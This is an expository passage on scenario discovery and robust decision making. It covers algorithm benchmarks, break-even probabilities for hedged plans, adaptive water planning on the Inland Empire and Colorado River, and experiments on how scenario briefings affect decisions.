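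The simplest remedy is to run new futures inside the box and measure its density again. With a model as slow as Lima's, 100 new runs would take one computer a little over eight hours. Some methods add runs near the edges of a box, where they are most useful. If the model is too slow for this, analysts can train an emulator to label more futures, as Arzamasov (2019) did in *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction*.

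### The 2026 benchmark

Researchers had tested most of these variants on examples of their own choosing, which made the results hard to compare. ter Horst and colleagues therefore built a common set of tests in which the right answer is known. It consists of eight shapes, each of which represents a region of failures:

- in two dimensions, a tilted rectangle, a barbell (two circles joined by a bar), a segment of a ring, a sine wave and a star;
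- in three dimensions, a barbell, a segment of a ring and a saddle.

The shapes have edges that slant in one or more directions, curve, or both. The researchers can also blur a boundary by relabelling some successes just outside the shape as failures, with a probability that falls exponentially with distance from the edge. This imitates real models, in which failures and successes mix near the boundary. They can also add irrelevant random factors, up to a total of 30 dimensions, to test whether an algorithm still finds the few that matter.

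They used the tests to compare PRIM and CART with HHCART(D), an oblique decision tree. CART splits the runs on one factor at a time, but an oblique tree can split them on a weighted sum:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … ≤ v

The x's are the factors, the w's are weights and v is the dividing point. At each step, HHCART(D) finds the direction in which the failures are most spread out, and does the same for the successes. It reflects the data so that each direction lines up with an axis, and looks for the best split in the reflected data. It uses the slanted split only if it separates the runs better than an ordinary one. Unlike PCA-PRIM, it can choose a different angle in each region.

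The published comparison used only the tilted rectangle and the barbell, in two dimensions, with 10,000 points each and a moderately blurred boundary.

| Shape | Algorithm | Regions | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted rectangle | PRIM | 1 | 79% | 80% |
| Tilted rectangle | CART | 3 | 70% | 86% |
| Tilted rectangle | HHCART(D) | 2 | 80% | 84% |
| Barbell | PRIM | 2 | 68% | 93% |
| Barbell | CART | 4 | 77% | 90% |
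| Barbell | HHCART(D), four levels of splits | 1 | 88% | 79% |
| Barbell | HHCART(D), six levels of splits | 3 | 83% | 83% |

ter Horst and colleagues concluded that the newcomer did not outperform the established methods. On the rectangle, it slightly beat the chosen PRIM box on both measures, but it split a simple shape into two regions. On the barbell, its single region required four inequalities, each a weighted sum, and the version with three regions required seven. The researchers blame the way it chooses each split without regard to later ones, and the few angles it considers.

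The researchers' preference for PRIM depends heavily on its simplicity. On the F-score, the harmonic mean of coverage and density, HHCART(D) scores 82 percent on the rectangle against 80 for PRIM, and 83 on the barbell against 79. PRIM's two boxes also leave out the bar between the barbell's circles, so a description based on them would omit the failures there. The researchers measured simplicity by counting regions and inspecting the rules, without asking decision makers which they understood.

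The researchers tested only two flat shapes. They present this as a first screening, after which they saw no reason to try HHCART(D) on harder problems. Ter Horst's earlier thesis went further, screening six oblique algorithms, testing the leading candidates with irrelevant factors and different sample sizes, and then applying HHCART(D) to a model of the European Union's energy transition. There the algorithm produced long rules that were effectively one-factor rules. For example, a rule such as "0.99 × demand + 0.02 × fuel price − 0.01 × growth is above 0.6" is practically the same as "demand is above 0.6".

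These results do not rule out every slanted method. Ter Horst suggests testing algorithms that plan the whole tree at once and use only a few factors in each split.

### Why a more accurate rule can be a worse briefing

ter Horst and colleagues give an example of the kind of rule an oblique tree might produce: 0.6 × GDP growth − 0.4 × fuel price + 1.2 × investment risk ≤ 2.5. A finance minister who hears "the plan fails if growth is below 2 percent" can look up the growth rate, ask an economist whether 2 percent is plausible, and decide what to do if growth slows. In the weighted sum, no factor has a limit of its own. The minister cannot say whether growth of 1 percent is a problem without also knowing the other two values, and would have difficulty noticing if one of the weights were wrong.

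The extra accuracy may also matter little. HHCART(D) gained four points of density over PRIM on the tilted rectangle, while changing one end of one range in the reservoir example moved the density by 17 points. A rule can fit the ensemble more closely without describing the real system any better, because the ensemble depends on chosen ranges and a model that may be wrong.

A simple rule that omits a dangerous region can do more harm than a complicated one, and engineers who monitor a dam by computer can easily use a weighted sum. Analysts can check a simple rule by examining the failures it misses. The box "river flow falls" misses 14 percent of the reservoirs' failures, but in all of those futures supply still meets at least 67 percent of demand. A city that mainly fears severe shortages can use this box, while one that must always meet 90 percent of demand needs the rule about supply and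 demand.

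## Turning failure conditions into a choice between plans

Once a group knows the conditions under which its plan fails, it has to decide whether to guard against them. A safer plan usually costs more in the futures where the original would have worked. Analysts can reduce this choice to a break-even probability, which is how likely the failure conditions would have to be for the safer plan to be worth its extra cost.

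### The break-even probability

Suppose scenario discovery finds a box of conditions in which a city's current plan fails, and analysts design a second plan to hedge against them. The table gives each plan's average regret in millions of dollars.

| Plan | Regret outside the box | Regret inside the box |
|---|---|---|
| Current plan | 2 | 30 |
| Hedged plan | 6 | 6 |

If p is the probability that the future falls inside the box, the expected regrets are:

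current plan: 30p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 28p

hedged plan: 6p + 6(1 − p) = 6

The two are equal when 28p = 4, so the break-even probability is 1/7, or about 14 percent. If the box is more likely than that, the hedged plan is better on average. The general formula is:

p* = c / (c + s)

Here c is the extra regret of hedging when the box does not occur (6 − 2 = 4) and s is the regret that hedging avoids when it does (30 − 6 = 24).

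The parties only have to agree on whether p is above or below one-seventh. An expert who thinks the box is 20 percent likely and another who thinks it is 60 percent likely should both choose the hedged plan. If their estimates are 5 and 40 percent, they disagree about the plan as well, and more evidence will help only if it could move one of them past 14 percent. The analysts could also look for a hedge with lower regret. If they can cut the regret from 6 to 3, the break-even probability falls to 1/28, or less than 4 percent, and both experts prefer the hedged plan.

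This calculation treats a regret of 30 as five times as bad as a regret of 6. A city that could not recover from the larger loss should choose the hedged plan at a lower probability of landing in the box. Under Savage's criterion, it would choose that plan however unlikely the box was.

The one-seventh figure also holds only if the current plan fails in every future inside the box and in none outside it. Real boxes include some successes and miss some failures. The table shows the effect if the current plan has a regret of 30 wherever it fails and 2 wherever it works.

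| Failure rate inside the box | Failure rate outside the box | Average regret inside | Average regret outside | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 30 | 2 | 14.3% |
| 100% | 5% | 30 | 3.4 | 9.8% |
| 100% | 10% | 30 | 4.8 | 4.8% |
| 72% | 0% | 22.2 | 2 | 19.8% |
| 72% | 3% | 22.2 | 2.8 | 16.4% |

Failures outside the box lower the break-even probability, because the hedge helps there too, and successes inside the box raise it. The two effects nearly cancel out in the last row, which has roughly the failure rates of the biofuel box. But if the plan also fails in 5 percent of the futures outside the box, a group that uses 14 percent would wrongly reject the hedge when the box has a 12 percent chance. If the plan fails in more than a seventh of the futures outside the box, the hedged plan is better however unlikely the box is. Both failure rates come from sampled futures,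 so they need the same reweighting as a density before being treated as probabilities.

When a decision depends on two unknowns, the break-even points form a line on a map of their possible values. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes such a map for the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, under which the US government compensates insurers for losses from very large attacks. In 2007, Congress was debating whether renewing the act would save or cost taxpayers money. RAND analysts ran a model with thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain factors. The two that mattered most were the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, about twice those of September 11, and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would compensate.

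The analysts put these two factors on the axes and shaded the region in which renewal was cheaper for taxpayers, which covered a wide range of assumptions. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had concluded that the act would be costly, but they had assumed that Congress would give uninsured owners nothing after a major attack. Assuming almost any other level of compensation would have reversed their conclusion. Members of Congress could therefore concentrate on whether that one assumption was believable.

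Congress renewed the act. Lempert and colleagues say the analysis contributed significantly to the debate, but this is RAND's assessment of its own work, and the vote alone does not show what persuaded members.

### Ways to write a better plan

A break-even calculation compares only existing plans. If none is good enough, the group has to write a better one, and RDM studies use several methods to do this.

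The oldest is assumption-based planning, which RAND developed for the US Army. Army planners had been extending current trends into one likely future, which became hard to defend when the Cold War ended. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, start instead from the assumptions in an existing plan and follow five steps:

1. Identify the assumptions whose failure would force significant changes in the plan.
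2. Find which of them plausible events could overturn within the planning period.
3. Define signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly indicate that an assumption is becoming more or less vulnerable.
4. Define shaping actions, which try to control whether the assumption holds.
5. Define hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case it fails.

In *Assumption-Based Planning*, a later book about the method, Dewar calls an assumption "load-bearing" if the plan's success depends heavily on it. Nasty surprises are most likely to come from assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. In his example of a dinner plan that depends on an unreliable car, having the car repaired is a shaping action and arranging to borrow a neighbour's is a hedging action. Hedging actions are usually harder to think of, because planners have to plan again as if the assumption had already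 failed.

Scenario discovery can do part of the first two steps, because the limits of a box mark where an assumption fails. The biofuel policy, for example, depends on the assumption that the country will have more than about 750 million tons of cheap biomass. The government could shape that supply by paying for research on higher-yielding crops. It could hedge by writing the law so that the 25 percent target falls if costs pass a ceiling. A signpost is harder to find, because nobody can observe the backstop price until the cheap supply runs out and producers start paying it. The government would have to watch something else, such as the cost of growing energy crops on poor land.

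Reading an organisation's documents and interviewing its planners can sometimes reveal assumptions that the model leaves out, which a search of model runs cannot find. Dewar describes a manufacturer whose plans took a booming economy for granted. The head of planning seemed surprised when the consultants pointed this out.

An adaptive plan combines near-term actions with signposts and planned responses. An agency does some of the work now, watches a few indicators as signposts, and builds more if one crosses a threshold, whereas a static plan fixes a schedule of investments for decades. In RDM, analysts can write these rules into the model and test them over the whole ensemble, as they would any other plan.

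Many-objective RDM uses an evolutionary algorithm to propose the plans and keeps those that no other plan beats on every objective. Analysts then stress-test these plans as usual. The University of Colorado Boulder's *Establishing a Framework for Robust Planning in the Colorado River Basin* applies this method to the Colorado River, using eight objectives for the reliability, resilience and vulnerability of water storage and supply. Such an algorithm can generate thousands of reservoir operating rules, including some that no negotiator would have thought of, and the parties can see the trade-offs before deciding how much each objective matters.

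The algorithm can also discard a good hedge before the stress test. In the city's example, regret outside the box is 2 for the current plan and 6 for the hedged plan. If the search scores plans only in futures outside the box, and the hedged plan is no better on any other objective, the algorithm will drop it. Analysts can avoid this by including some difficult futures in the search, but scoring each candidate then takes more model runs.

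In dynamic adaptive pathways, planners map the point at which each measure stops meeting the goal and the measures that could follow it. Suppose raising a dike would protect a city until the sea has risen by 50 centimetres, while a storm-surge barrier would work until the rise reaches 2 metres. The city could raise the dike now and build the barrier later, or build the barrier immediately. The sea would reach the 50-centimetre limit in 50 years if it rose 1 centimetre a year and in 25 years if it rose 2, so the map records the limit as a sea level and gives a range of dates. The map also shows which early choices would rule out later ones, such as allowing houses on the land the barrier would need.

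### Carrots and sticks in climate policy

Governments can discourage emissions with a carbon tax or reward cleaner technology with a subsidy. In 2000, David Robalino and Robert Lempert examined when a government should use both. They simulated individual buyers who wanted different things from a technology and could learn from one another's experience, and they ran the model under many combinations of assumptions.

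The tax and subsidy together did better than the tax alone when early buyers created large enough benefits for others. This could happen when buyers' preferences varied and either costs fell as more people adopted the technology or later buyers learned from earlier ones. Robalino and Lempert concluded that even a modest expectation of such benefits, or of serious damage from climate change, would make subsidies a promising hedge. By this break-even argument, a government can have good reason to add the subsidy even if it thinks these conditions are less likely than not.

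In 2016, Edmundo Molina-Perez studied a similar question for the whole world: how the Green Climate Fund, an international body that finances the shift away from fossil fuels, might spread clean energy technology from advanced to emerging economies. He compared seven policies that mixed carbon taxes with subsidies for technology and research, plus a baseline with no additional action. He created 3,600 futures by combining each of 12 versions of how the climate responds to emissions with 300 Latin hypercube samples of seven technological factors.

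Three of his futures differed only in the returns on research into clean energy relative to fossil fuels. In two of them, the best policy for that future kept warming below 2 °C through 2100, but in the third, even the best policy did not. A break-even probability doesn't help in a future like the third, because every plan on the list fails and the group needs new ones.

Both studies were research exercises done outside the planning process of any government or of the fund, and no agency's decision depended on them. They are evidence of how the policies compare in a model.

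### The Inland Empire water plan

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in Southern California, served about 800,000 people when RAND began working with it. Its 2005 plan aimed to meet rapid growth by using 75 percent more groundwater and 600 percent more recycled water, and did not account for climate change. In 2007, RAND helped the agency revisit the plan.

In *Developing and Applying Uncertain Global Climate Change Projections for Regional Water Management*, Groves, Yates and Tebaldi (2008) describe a way to generate large numbers of daily sequences of future local weather that reflect climate projections while keeping many of the statistical properties of the historical record. They found that by 2040 climate change could raise outdoor water demand by up to 10 percent, cut local supply by up to 40 percent and reduce sustainable groundwater yields by up to 15 percent.

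*Long-Term Water Management Under Climate Uncertainty* (Lempert 2008) reports how the 2005 plan performed in 200 futures that varied six factors. In one mild future, the plan cost $3.3 billion over its lifetime and had no shortages. In a hotter, drier one, it cost $3.4 billion plus $1.9 billion in losses from shortages. The agency counted as a failure any total above $3.75 billion, which was 20 percent more than its best estimate. The plan failed in 120 of the 200 futures.

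The team had first drawn up four scenarios in the conventional way, by combining a wetter or drier climate with success or failure in meeting the agency's goals for recycling and groundwater. These suggested that meeting the goals would help to manage the risk. Scenario discovery instead found three conditions that together led to high costs, and missing the goals was not among them:

- Precipitation falls by at least 10 percent.
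- The share of rain that soaks into the region's aquifers falls by at least 3 percent.
- Climate change affects imported water more than expected.

Lempert and colleagues conclude that the plan should do reasonably well unless all three conditions occur. This is hard to accept given the earlier account, in which Lempert reports that the three factors explain 70 percent of the high-cost futures. If this figure is the coverage, 84 of the 120 failures lie inside the box and 36 outside it. The box contains at least 84 runs, so at most 116 lie outside, and the plan fails in at least 31 percent of those. The agency therefore had a reason to change its plan even if it did not expect the three conditions to occur together.

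The researchers then compared nine plans, some static and some adaptive. Under an adaptive plan, the agency would check every five years whether the projected gap between supply and demand exceeded a set threshold, and would act if it did. The table shows four of the results.

| Plan | High-cost futures out of 200 |
|---|---|
| 2005 plan, never revised | 120 |
| 2005 plan with all near-term enhancements, never revised | Almost none |
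| 2005 plan, revised when needed | About 30 |
| 2005 plan with more recycling and water storage, revised when needed | 25 |

Most of the improvement came from allowing revisions, which required no additional building at the start. The extra recycling and storage removed only about five more high-cost futures. The researchers lacked good cost data for the enhancements and ranked the plans by how hard they would be to carry out, so the agency could not calculate a break-even probability for adding the extra recycling and storage.

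Accounts of what the agency did next differ. According to Lempert and colleagues, it chose the plan in the table's last row, with more recycling and a programme for storing surplus water for dry years. Lempert wrote in 2008 that the analysis helped it decide to spend more in the near term on helping customers use less water. Both accounts report that the agency planned to monitor conditions and adapt, but neither follows it long enough to show whether the five-yearly checks took place or led to new investment.

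### The Colorado River Basin Study

The Colorado River supplies nearly 40 million people and more than 4.5 million acres of farmland in seven US states, and part of its water goes to Mexico. In 2010, the states and the US Bureau of Reclamation, which manage the river together, began studying whether it could meet the states' needs over the next 50 years. The bureau first engaged RAND to try out RDM, then decided to use the method for the study itself.

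The analysts combined 1,959 river-flow sequences, drawn from records of past flows, reconstructions of earlier flows and climate projections, with six scenarios of water demand and two sets of operating rules. They simulated each of the resulting 23,508 futures month by month from 2012 to 2060. The Bureau of Reclamation's *System Reliability Analysis* (2012) reports the percentage of runs that missed each goal.

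Two goals received most attention. The lower states needed Lake Mead, the reservoir behind Hoover Dam, to stay above an elevation of 1,000 feet. The upper states needed to pass an average of at least 7.5 million acre-feet a year downstream over any ten years. (An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres.) Under current management, the basin could miss both goals in many futures.

The lower states were vulnerable mainly when the long-term average flow was below 15 million acre-feet a year and there was an eight-year drought with an average flow below 13 million. The historical record already contained both conditions. The upper states were vulnerable mainly when flows declined in ways that appeared only in climate projections.

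The participants then assembled four sets of measures, including desalination, wastewater reuse and conservation. One set focused on reliability and another on the environment. The third included every measure from those two sets, and the fourth included only the measures they shared. Each year, a simulated manager checked the levels of Lake Mead and Lake Powell and the river's flow over the previous five years. When these fell below set thresholds, the manager began the next measure on the list.

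In the futures with declining flows, the widest set and the reliability set left Lake Mead critically low in the fewest years, at a cost of $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. The environmental set cost $4.75 billion to $5.25 billion a year but protected the lake less well. Even the widest set failed in many futures. According to the U.S. Climate Resilience Toolkit's summary of the study, aggressive measures could reduce the basin's vulnerabilities by perhaps half.

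Evan Bloom extended the analysis in 2015 by varying the thresholds. Acting at the first signs of trouble reduced the number of futures in which the basin missed its goals, but widened the range of possible costs. He also drew up a pathway in which managers would have added 2.1 million acre-feet a year by 2030 through new supply or reduced demand. If the evidence by then pointed to a severe decline in flows, they would need more than 3.6 million in the following decade.

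Bloom's results also included a break-even probability. If basin managers think a severe decline is about 30 percent likely, the study's measures will probably be insufficient, and the managers should look for more radical options, such as water markets, new pricing and new technologies.

After the study, water managers in the basin went ahead with the measures that carried the least regret. This was much less than the simulated strategy, in which a manager started new projects automatically whenever a threshold was crossed. Individual agencies also acted. The U.S. Climate Resilience Toolkit reports that the Southern Nevada Water Authority has spent nearly $1.5 billion preparing for lower lake levels, including on a deeper intake in Lake Mead. The intake protects Las Vegas's access to the water but does not stop the lake from falling.

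The drought turned out to be longer and more severe than expected, according to *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022). If the reservoirs drop far enough, dam operators can release less water. Western Resource Advocates, a conservation group, warns that this would force the lower states to make larger cuts than they are planning for.

### When signposts arrive late or nobody acts

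Both water studies simulated managers who read the signs correctly and responded every time, which real managers may not do. If the Inland Empire agency failed to act on its checks in half of all futures because of cost, politics or neglect, the average number of high-cost futures would be about 75 instead of 30.

The city's example can show how reliable the response has to be. Suppose an adaptive plan has a regret of 3 outside the box, where the only extra cost is monitoring. Inside the box, it has a regret of 8 if the city sees the signpost and acts in time, and 31 if it does not. Let s be the chance that the city acts in time. The expected regret is:

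adaptive plan: 3(1 − p) + p[8s + 31(1 − s)] = 3 + 28p − 23ps

| Probability of the box | Current plan | Hedged plan | Adaptive plan, if the city always acts in time | Reliability needed to beat both other plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.8 | 6 | 3.5 | 43% |
| 20% | 7.6 | 6 | 4.0 | 57% |
| 40% | 13.2 | 6 | 5.0 | 89% |

If the conditions in the box have a 10 percent chance of occurring, a city that responds to signposts only half the time still gains from the adaptive plan. At 40 percent, the city should pay for the hedge now unless it will respond at least nine times out of ten. Above 60 percent, the hedged plan is better even if the city responds to every signpost. Comparing the adaptive plan only with the unrevised plan therefore makes the adaptive plan look better than it is.

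Whether a response comes in time depends on how long it takes to carry out. For the dike, the sea level at which the city must start building the barrier is:

starting level = limit of the dike − (rate of rise × years needed to build)

If the barrier takes 15 years, the city should start at 35 centimetres when the sea is rising 1 centimetre a year, and at 20 centimetres when it is rising 2 centimetres a year. A city that expects the slower rate and waits for 35 centimetres will have only seven and a half years left if the sea is rising at the faster rate. The signpost should therefore include the rate of rise as well as the level.

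Some conditions also take years to confirm. Nobody can confirm an eight-year drought until eight years have passed, which is one reason to watch lake levels and the last five years of flow instead. But shorter records produce more false alarms, since a wet year can follow five dry ones.

Bloom modelled this delay with Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities as evidence arrives. In his example, a planner in 2012 gives a 50 percent chance to declining flows, 25 percent to severely declining flows and 25 percent to everything else. The river then follows a severely declining path. By 2040 she has ruled out "everything else" but still gives some probability to the milder decline, although the pathway required a choice in 2030 between 2.1 and 3.6 million acre-feet.

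She may not need that much certainty, because a signpost is useful once it moves her estimate past the break-even probability. Suppose, for illustration, that a dry decade has an 80 percent chance under a severe decline, 50 percent under an ordinary decline and 10 percent otherwise. If she multiplies her starting probabilities by these figures and rescales them to add up to 100 percent, she would give the severe case a 42 percent chance after one dry decade and, repeating the calculation, 56 percent after two. Even 56 percent is far from proof, but 42 percent already exceeds the 30 percent at which Bloom's analysis favours looking for more radical options.

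Signposts can also fail for reasons that have less to do with evidence. Dewar and colleagues warn that a signpost must be unambiguous and must not result from a deliberate attempt to mislead. They were writing about military planning, but a water district that would have to pay for the next project also has reasons to dispute a reading.

An organisation can also understand the warning but act too slowly. Dewar reports that in late 2000 the manufacturer's head of planning agreed to think through a downturn, but the market fell before the company had fully done so. He adds that the company was not entirely surprised, which is a modest benefit. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, scenario planning is seldom enough unless the organisation also monitors change, adapts its strategy and keeps learning.

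Planners can reduce this risk by agreeing on the response, the money and the person responsible when they set the threshold. The Inland Empire agency had an advantage because water agencies generally update their long-range plans every few years, so it could add the check to that routine. On the Colorado, seven states would have to accept a trigger that might commit them to billions of dollars in spending. Bloom treated the thresholds in his pathway as points at which the states would hold a formal review, and did not expect the pathway to run automatically. A review gives the states a chance to catch a false alarm, but it also gives any state that opposes the spending a chance to delay it.

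## How people decide when briefed with scenarios

RDM improves a decision only if people choose differently after seeing its results. Researchers have studied this with a simulated fishery, different descriptions of a box, and workshops for water managers. A separate team studied experts on roads and ports doing ordinary scenario planning, in which people work through a few written storylines about the future.

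### Forecasts and scenarios in a simulated fishery

Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017), in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, asked people to recommend a policy for managing a fishery with conflicting economic and environmental goals. Each participant explored the options on one of two versions of a computer dashboard, assigned at random. One version showed forecasts with best-estimate probabilities, and the other showed a set of scenarios without probabilities.

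*Considering the Role of Individual Cognition When Using Scenarios* (Maven's Notebook, 2023), an account of a talk by the co-author Andrew Parker, reports that there were 79 possible policies. The researchers had identified 18 as having a relatively high expected value, and 5 of those as robust. The two groups explored the options in similar ways, and equal numbers found a policy with high expected value. But the scenario group chose one of the five robust policies significantly more often. "Significantly" here means that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but does not indicate how large it was. Someone picking at random among the 18 would choose a robust policy 28 percent of the time.

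Gong and colleagues think the difference arose largely because the scenario group paid more attention to the worst futures. People in the forecast group were more likely to agree that they had pictured a single future and planned for it, even though only they had probabilities for the alternatives.

*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, the Center for Research on Environmental Decisions' description of the planned experiments, set out a more ambitious original aim. The starting list of options would leave out the best adaptive policy, and the researchers predicted that scenarios would make people more likely to discover it. The published result is mainly about which policy people chose. Since both groups explored the options similarly, it is weak evidence that scenarios help people invent better plans, which RDM's fifth step requires them to do.

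### Was the robust choice the better one?

The project description calls finding the adaptive policy the "correct" decision. Setting this measure in advance kept the researchers from picking a flattering one later, but the measure is RDM's own criterion, because it rewards policies that do well over a wide range of futures. An experiment scored this way can show that scenarios lead people to choose what RDM would recommend, but not that the recommendation is right.

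The groups did about equally well on expected value, the measure a Bayesian would use, so the scenario group seems to have gained robustness without giving up much expected value. However, the task made this easy, because all five robust policies were also among the 18 with high expected value.

Robustness can cost much more than this. In the earlier comparison of three water projects, using the first expert's probabilities, a planner who gives the worst case some weight might choose the mixed plan and give up $6 million on average compared with the plan that has the highest average. A planner who considers only the worst case would choose desalination and give up $24 million.

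Whether the extra attention is a bias also depends on how likely the bad futures are. In the earlier break-even example, hedging is worthwhile if the chance of a future in the box is more than one in seven. If the true chance is 10 percent but a vivid briefing leads officials to act as if it were 20 percent, they will pay for a hedge that is not worth its cost. If the true chance is 20 percent but a briefing built around the most likely future leads them to ignore the box, they will turn down a worthwhile hedge. Scenarios would correct the second mistake but could cause the first.

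Parker gave several reasons to expect people to overestimate how likely a scenario is. Stories are easy to recall, and people tend to judge what they recall easily as more likely. They may also treat scenarios presented side by side as equally likely. And they may commit the conjunction fallacy, judging a detailed combination of events to be more probable than one of the events alone.

People could make this last error with the biofuel box. Its limits cover 56 percent of the tested range for biomass supply, 45 percent for the backstop price and 37 percent for the elasticity of demand, but only 11 percent of the futures meet all three conditions. Each added condition makes the scenario easier to picture but reduces the number of futures in the box.

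Lisa Wainger, who chaired the session, suggested that the fishery experiment had manipulated its participants a little, and asked whether this was sometimes beneficial. Parker replied that the researchers had told participants the scenarios were not necessarily equally likely, and that participants had discovered they could protect the fishery against unlikely but frightening futures at little extra cost. His second point is a good defence when protection costs little, as it did in this task.

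Wainger was also concerned that describing outcomes as losses can push people towards a particular action. Parker mentioned a package of ground beef labelled both "80% lean" and "20% fat". A briefing on the biofuel policy could also give both descriptions, reporting that the policy cost too much in 72 percent of the futures inside the box and was affordable in 28 percent, and that it was affordable in 90 percent of all the futures tested.

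An experiment could test for bias more directly because researchers can set the odds, which nobody knows under deep uncertainty. They could show scenarios to two groups, telling one that the worst case has a 1 percent chance and the other that it has a 30 percent chance. If both groups chose the expensive protection equally often, they would be reacting to the story and ignoring the odds.

Forecast accuracy is an unreliable way to judge decisions. *The Forecast Trap* (Boettiger, 2022) used classic examples from fisheries management to show that choosing the model with the most accurate forecasts can lead to worse results for the fishery. Judging by outcomes is also unreliable, since a city that prepares for a drought that never comes may still have decided well.

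Lempert's slides on climate impact modelling, *Modeling Uncertainty in IAV* (2016), list three criteria for analysis that supports decisions. Roughly, people should find the analysis relevant (salience), fair (legitimacy) and believable (credibility). These qualities affect whether anyone uses the analysis, but a persuasive analysis of a bad model could have all three.

### Discovered scenarios and written ones

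The fishery scenarios tested a general way of presenting uncertainty, while Parker and colleagues' 2015 study examined the output of scenario discovery itself, through two experiments and interviews. The participants were members of the public, according to Parker's talk.

The experiments tested rotated factors, the weighted sums that methods such as PCA-PRIM use to fit slanted boundaries. Parker and colleagues found that people preferred rotated descriptions for their greater accuracy and simplicity, but mainly when the combined factors were conceptually similar. For instance, rainfall and river flow could combine into "wetter or drier", while a sum of fuel yield and drivers' response to prices has no everyday name. Parker later suggested accepting a slightly less accurate rotation if it stays closer to the original factors.

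This supports the preference for plain boxes in the 2026 benchmark. But the experiments measured preferences, and people might prefer one description and still make the same decision with another.

In the interviews, experts found qualitative scenarios easier to understand and most useful for scoping a problem. They thought the discovered scenarios contained more relevant information and were more useful for understanding trade-offs and choosing among them.

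Water managers gave similar answers. While RAND was analysing the Inland Empire plan, it held four workshops with the agency's managers and technical staff, local elected officials and community members. The first three compared traditional scenarios, probabilistic forecasts and RDM with scenario discovery. Lempert reports the participants' ratings of two of the formats:

| Statement | Traditional scenarios | Scenario discovery |
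|---|---|---|
| Provides results that can be used in planning | Agree somewhat | Agree strongly |
| Provides information on how to improve the plan | Agree somewhat | Agree somewhat |
| Is easy to explain to decision makers | Agree somewhat | Disagree strongly |

The format that was easier to explain was also more misleading. If a team had chosen it because it was easier to explain, they would have drawn the agency's attention to its recycling and groundwater goals instead of the conditions that led to high costs.

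The fourth workshop compared ways of presenting RDM results. Participants preferred scatter plots, in which each future is a dot, to histograms. Afterwards, 35 percent said the consequences of bad climate change seemed more serious than before, 40 percent thought bad outcomes for the agency were more likely, and 75 percent had more confidence in its planners' ability to manage the effects. If 20 people took part, 35 percent would be seven people. Participants were also relying on their memory of what they had thought before. They answered just after a workshop run by the method's developers, which may have encouraged agreeable answers.

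The 40 percent figure is hard to interpret because the survey cannot separate two explanations. If participants raised their estimates because the plan failed in 120 of 200 futures, they mistook a share of sampled runs for a probability. But the analysis also drew on climate projections, which do bear on likelihood, so the change may have been reasonable.

Lempert concluded that briefers should present effective responses along with the uncertainty. The European Environment Agency's review of scenario research, *Looking back on looking forward* (2009), supports this, noting that managers may reject scenarios that identify threats with no viable response. This tempts briefers to leave out the futures in which every plan fails, although those are the ones for which a group most needs new plans.

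The review also describes a comparison of 22 scenario exercises, in which none of the model-based ones included surprises. An audience that sees hundreds of futures may not realise that all of them lack surprises.

### Transport experts before and after a workshop

Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, tested experts who were advising on real investments. They ran day-long workshops at a state transport department, an ocean port and a federal transport agency in the United States. Each host agency invited company executives, government planners and others who knew the region, and told them their views would inform its plans for the next 30 years.

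The researchers wrote four scenarios using the conventional method of choosing driving forces first, so the workshops tested scenario planning rather than scenario discovery. At the first two workshops, experts recorded whether the agency should make each investment and how confident they were. The researchers then randomly assigned them to scenarios while balancing the types of organisation. Groups of 10 to 15 discussed their scenario, and each member divided 100 points among the investments and vetoed one to three as wasteful. The experts then answered the original questions again, and a third time after hearing about all the scenarios.

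Two earlier experiments with students gave conflicting results on whether scenarios reduce overconfidence. MBA students gave wider ranges around their forecasts after using scenarios, but psychology students became more confident than a control group. Phadnis and colleagues found no overall change in confidence. At the port, average confidence was 81 percent both before and after the experts saw several scenarios, although 198 of 285 individual judgments changed.

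Working with a single scenario changed opinions more predictably. At the port, participants changed 62 judgments about investments that their group had found useful in its scenario. Of these, 63 percent became more favourable, compared with 47 percent of all changed judgments. Participants changed another 70 judgments about investments that their group had found wasteful, and 69 percent of these became less favourable, compared with 53 percent of all changed judgments.

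This result is weaker than it looks. The experts' own votes determined which investments counted as useful, so some agreement between votes and later judgments was inevitable. Phadnis and colleagues report p-values below 0.001, but a one-sided binomial test on their published counts gives about 0.01 and 0.006. Their tests also treat all judgments as independent, even though each expert judged up to 15 investments.

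If the effect is real, it matters for scenario discovery, because briefers often present a single box. The biofuel box covers 11 percent of the tested futures, and officials who spend a meeting discussing it may turn against the policy more than that share justifies. Briefers could reduce this risk by also describing a region where the policy works, such as the leaves of the CART tree that contain no failures.

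Scenarios had less influence on people who were already sure. After the single scenario, experts at the port changed only 19 of the 52 judgments they had made with complete certainty, compared with 71 percent of all judgments. Part of the gap arises because someone who is already certain cannot become more certain.

The federal workshop tested whether scenarios make experts prefer flexible strategies. For each of 13 types of infrastructure, 27 experts chose among four strategies, which ranged from building specific projects to setting aside money for that type of infrastructure.

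| Strategy | Before the workshop | After several scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Specific projects (least flexible) | 65% | 50% |
| 2 | 15% | 15% |
| 3 | 12% | 23% |
| 4: Allocated funds (most flexible) | 7% | 11% |

On average, each expert moved away from the least flexible strategy for about two of the 13 types, a modest change in the direction RDM's advocates would want. But the questionnaire indicated which strategies were more flexible, and the workshop had no control group because the agency needed every participant's advice. A day of discussion without scenarios might have had the same effect. Phadnis and colleagues add that the experts were not accountable for their recommendations and used the scenarios only once, while some companies use them continually.

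### What participants understood

People can state preferences, give ratings and change their minds without understanding what they were shown. The Inland Empire surveys aimed to measure participants' grasp of the concepts, and Lempert concluded that RDM needed more work before policymakers could easily understand it. But the ratings of how easily people could explain a format are opinions, and someone can find a briefing clear and still misread it.

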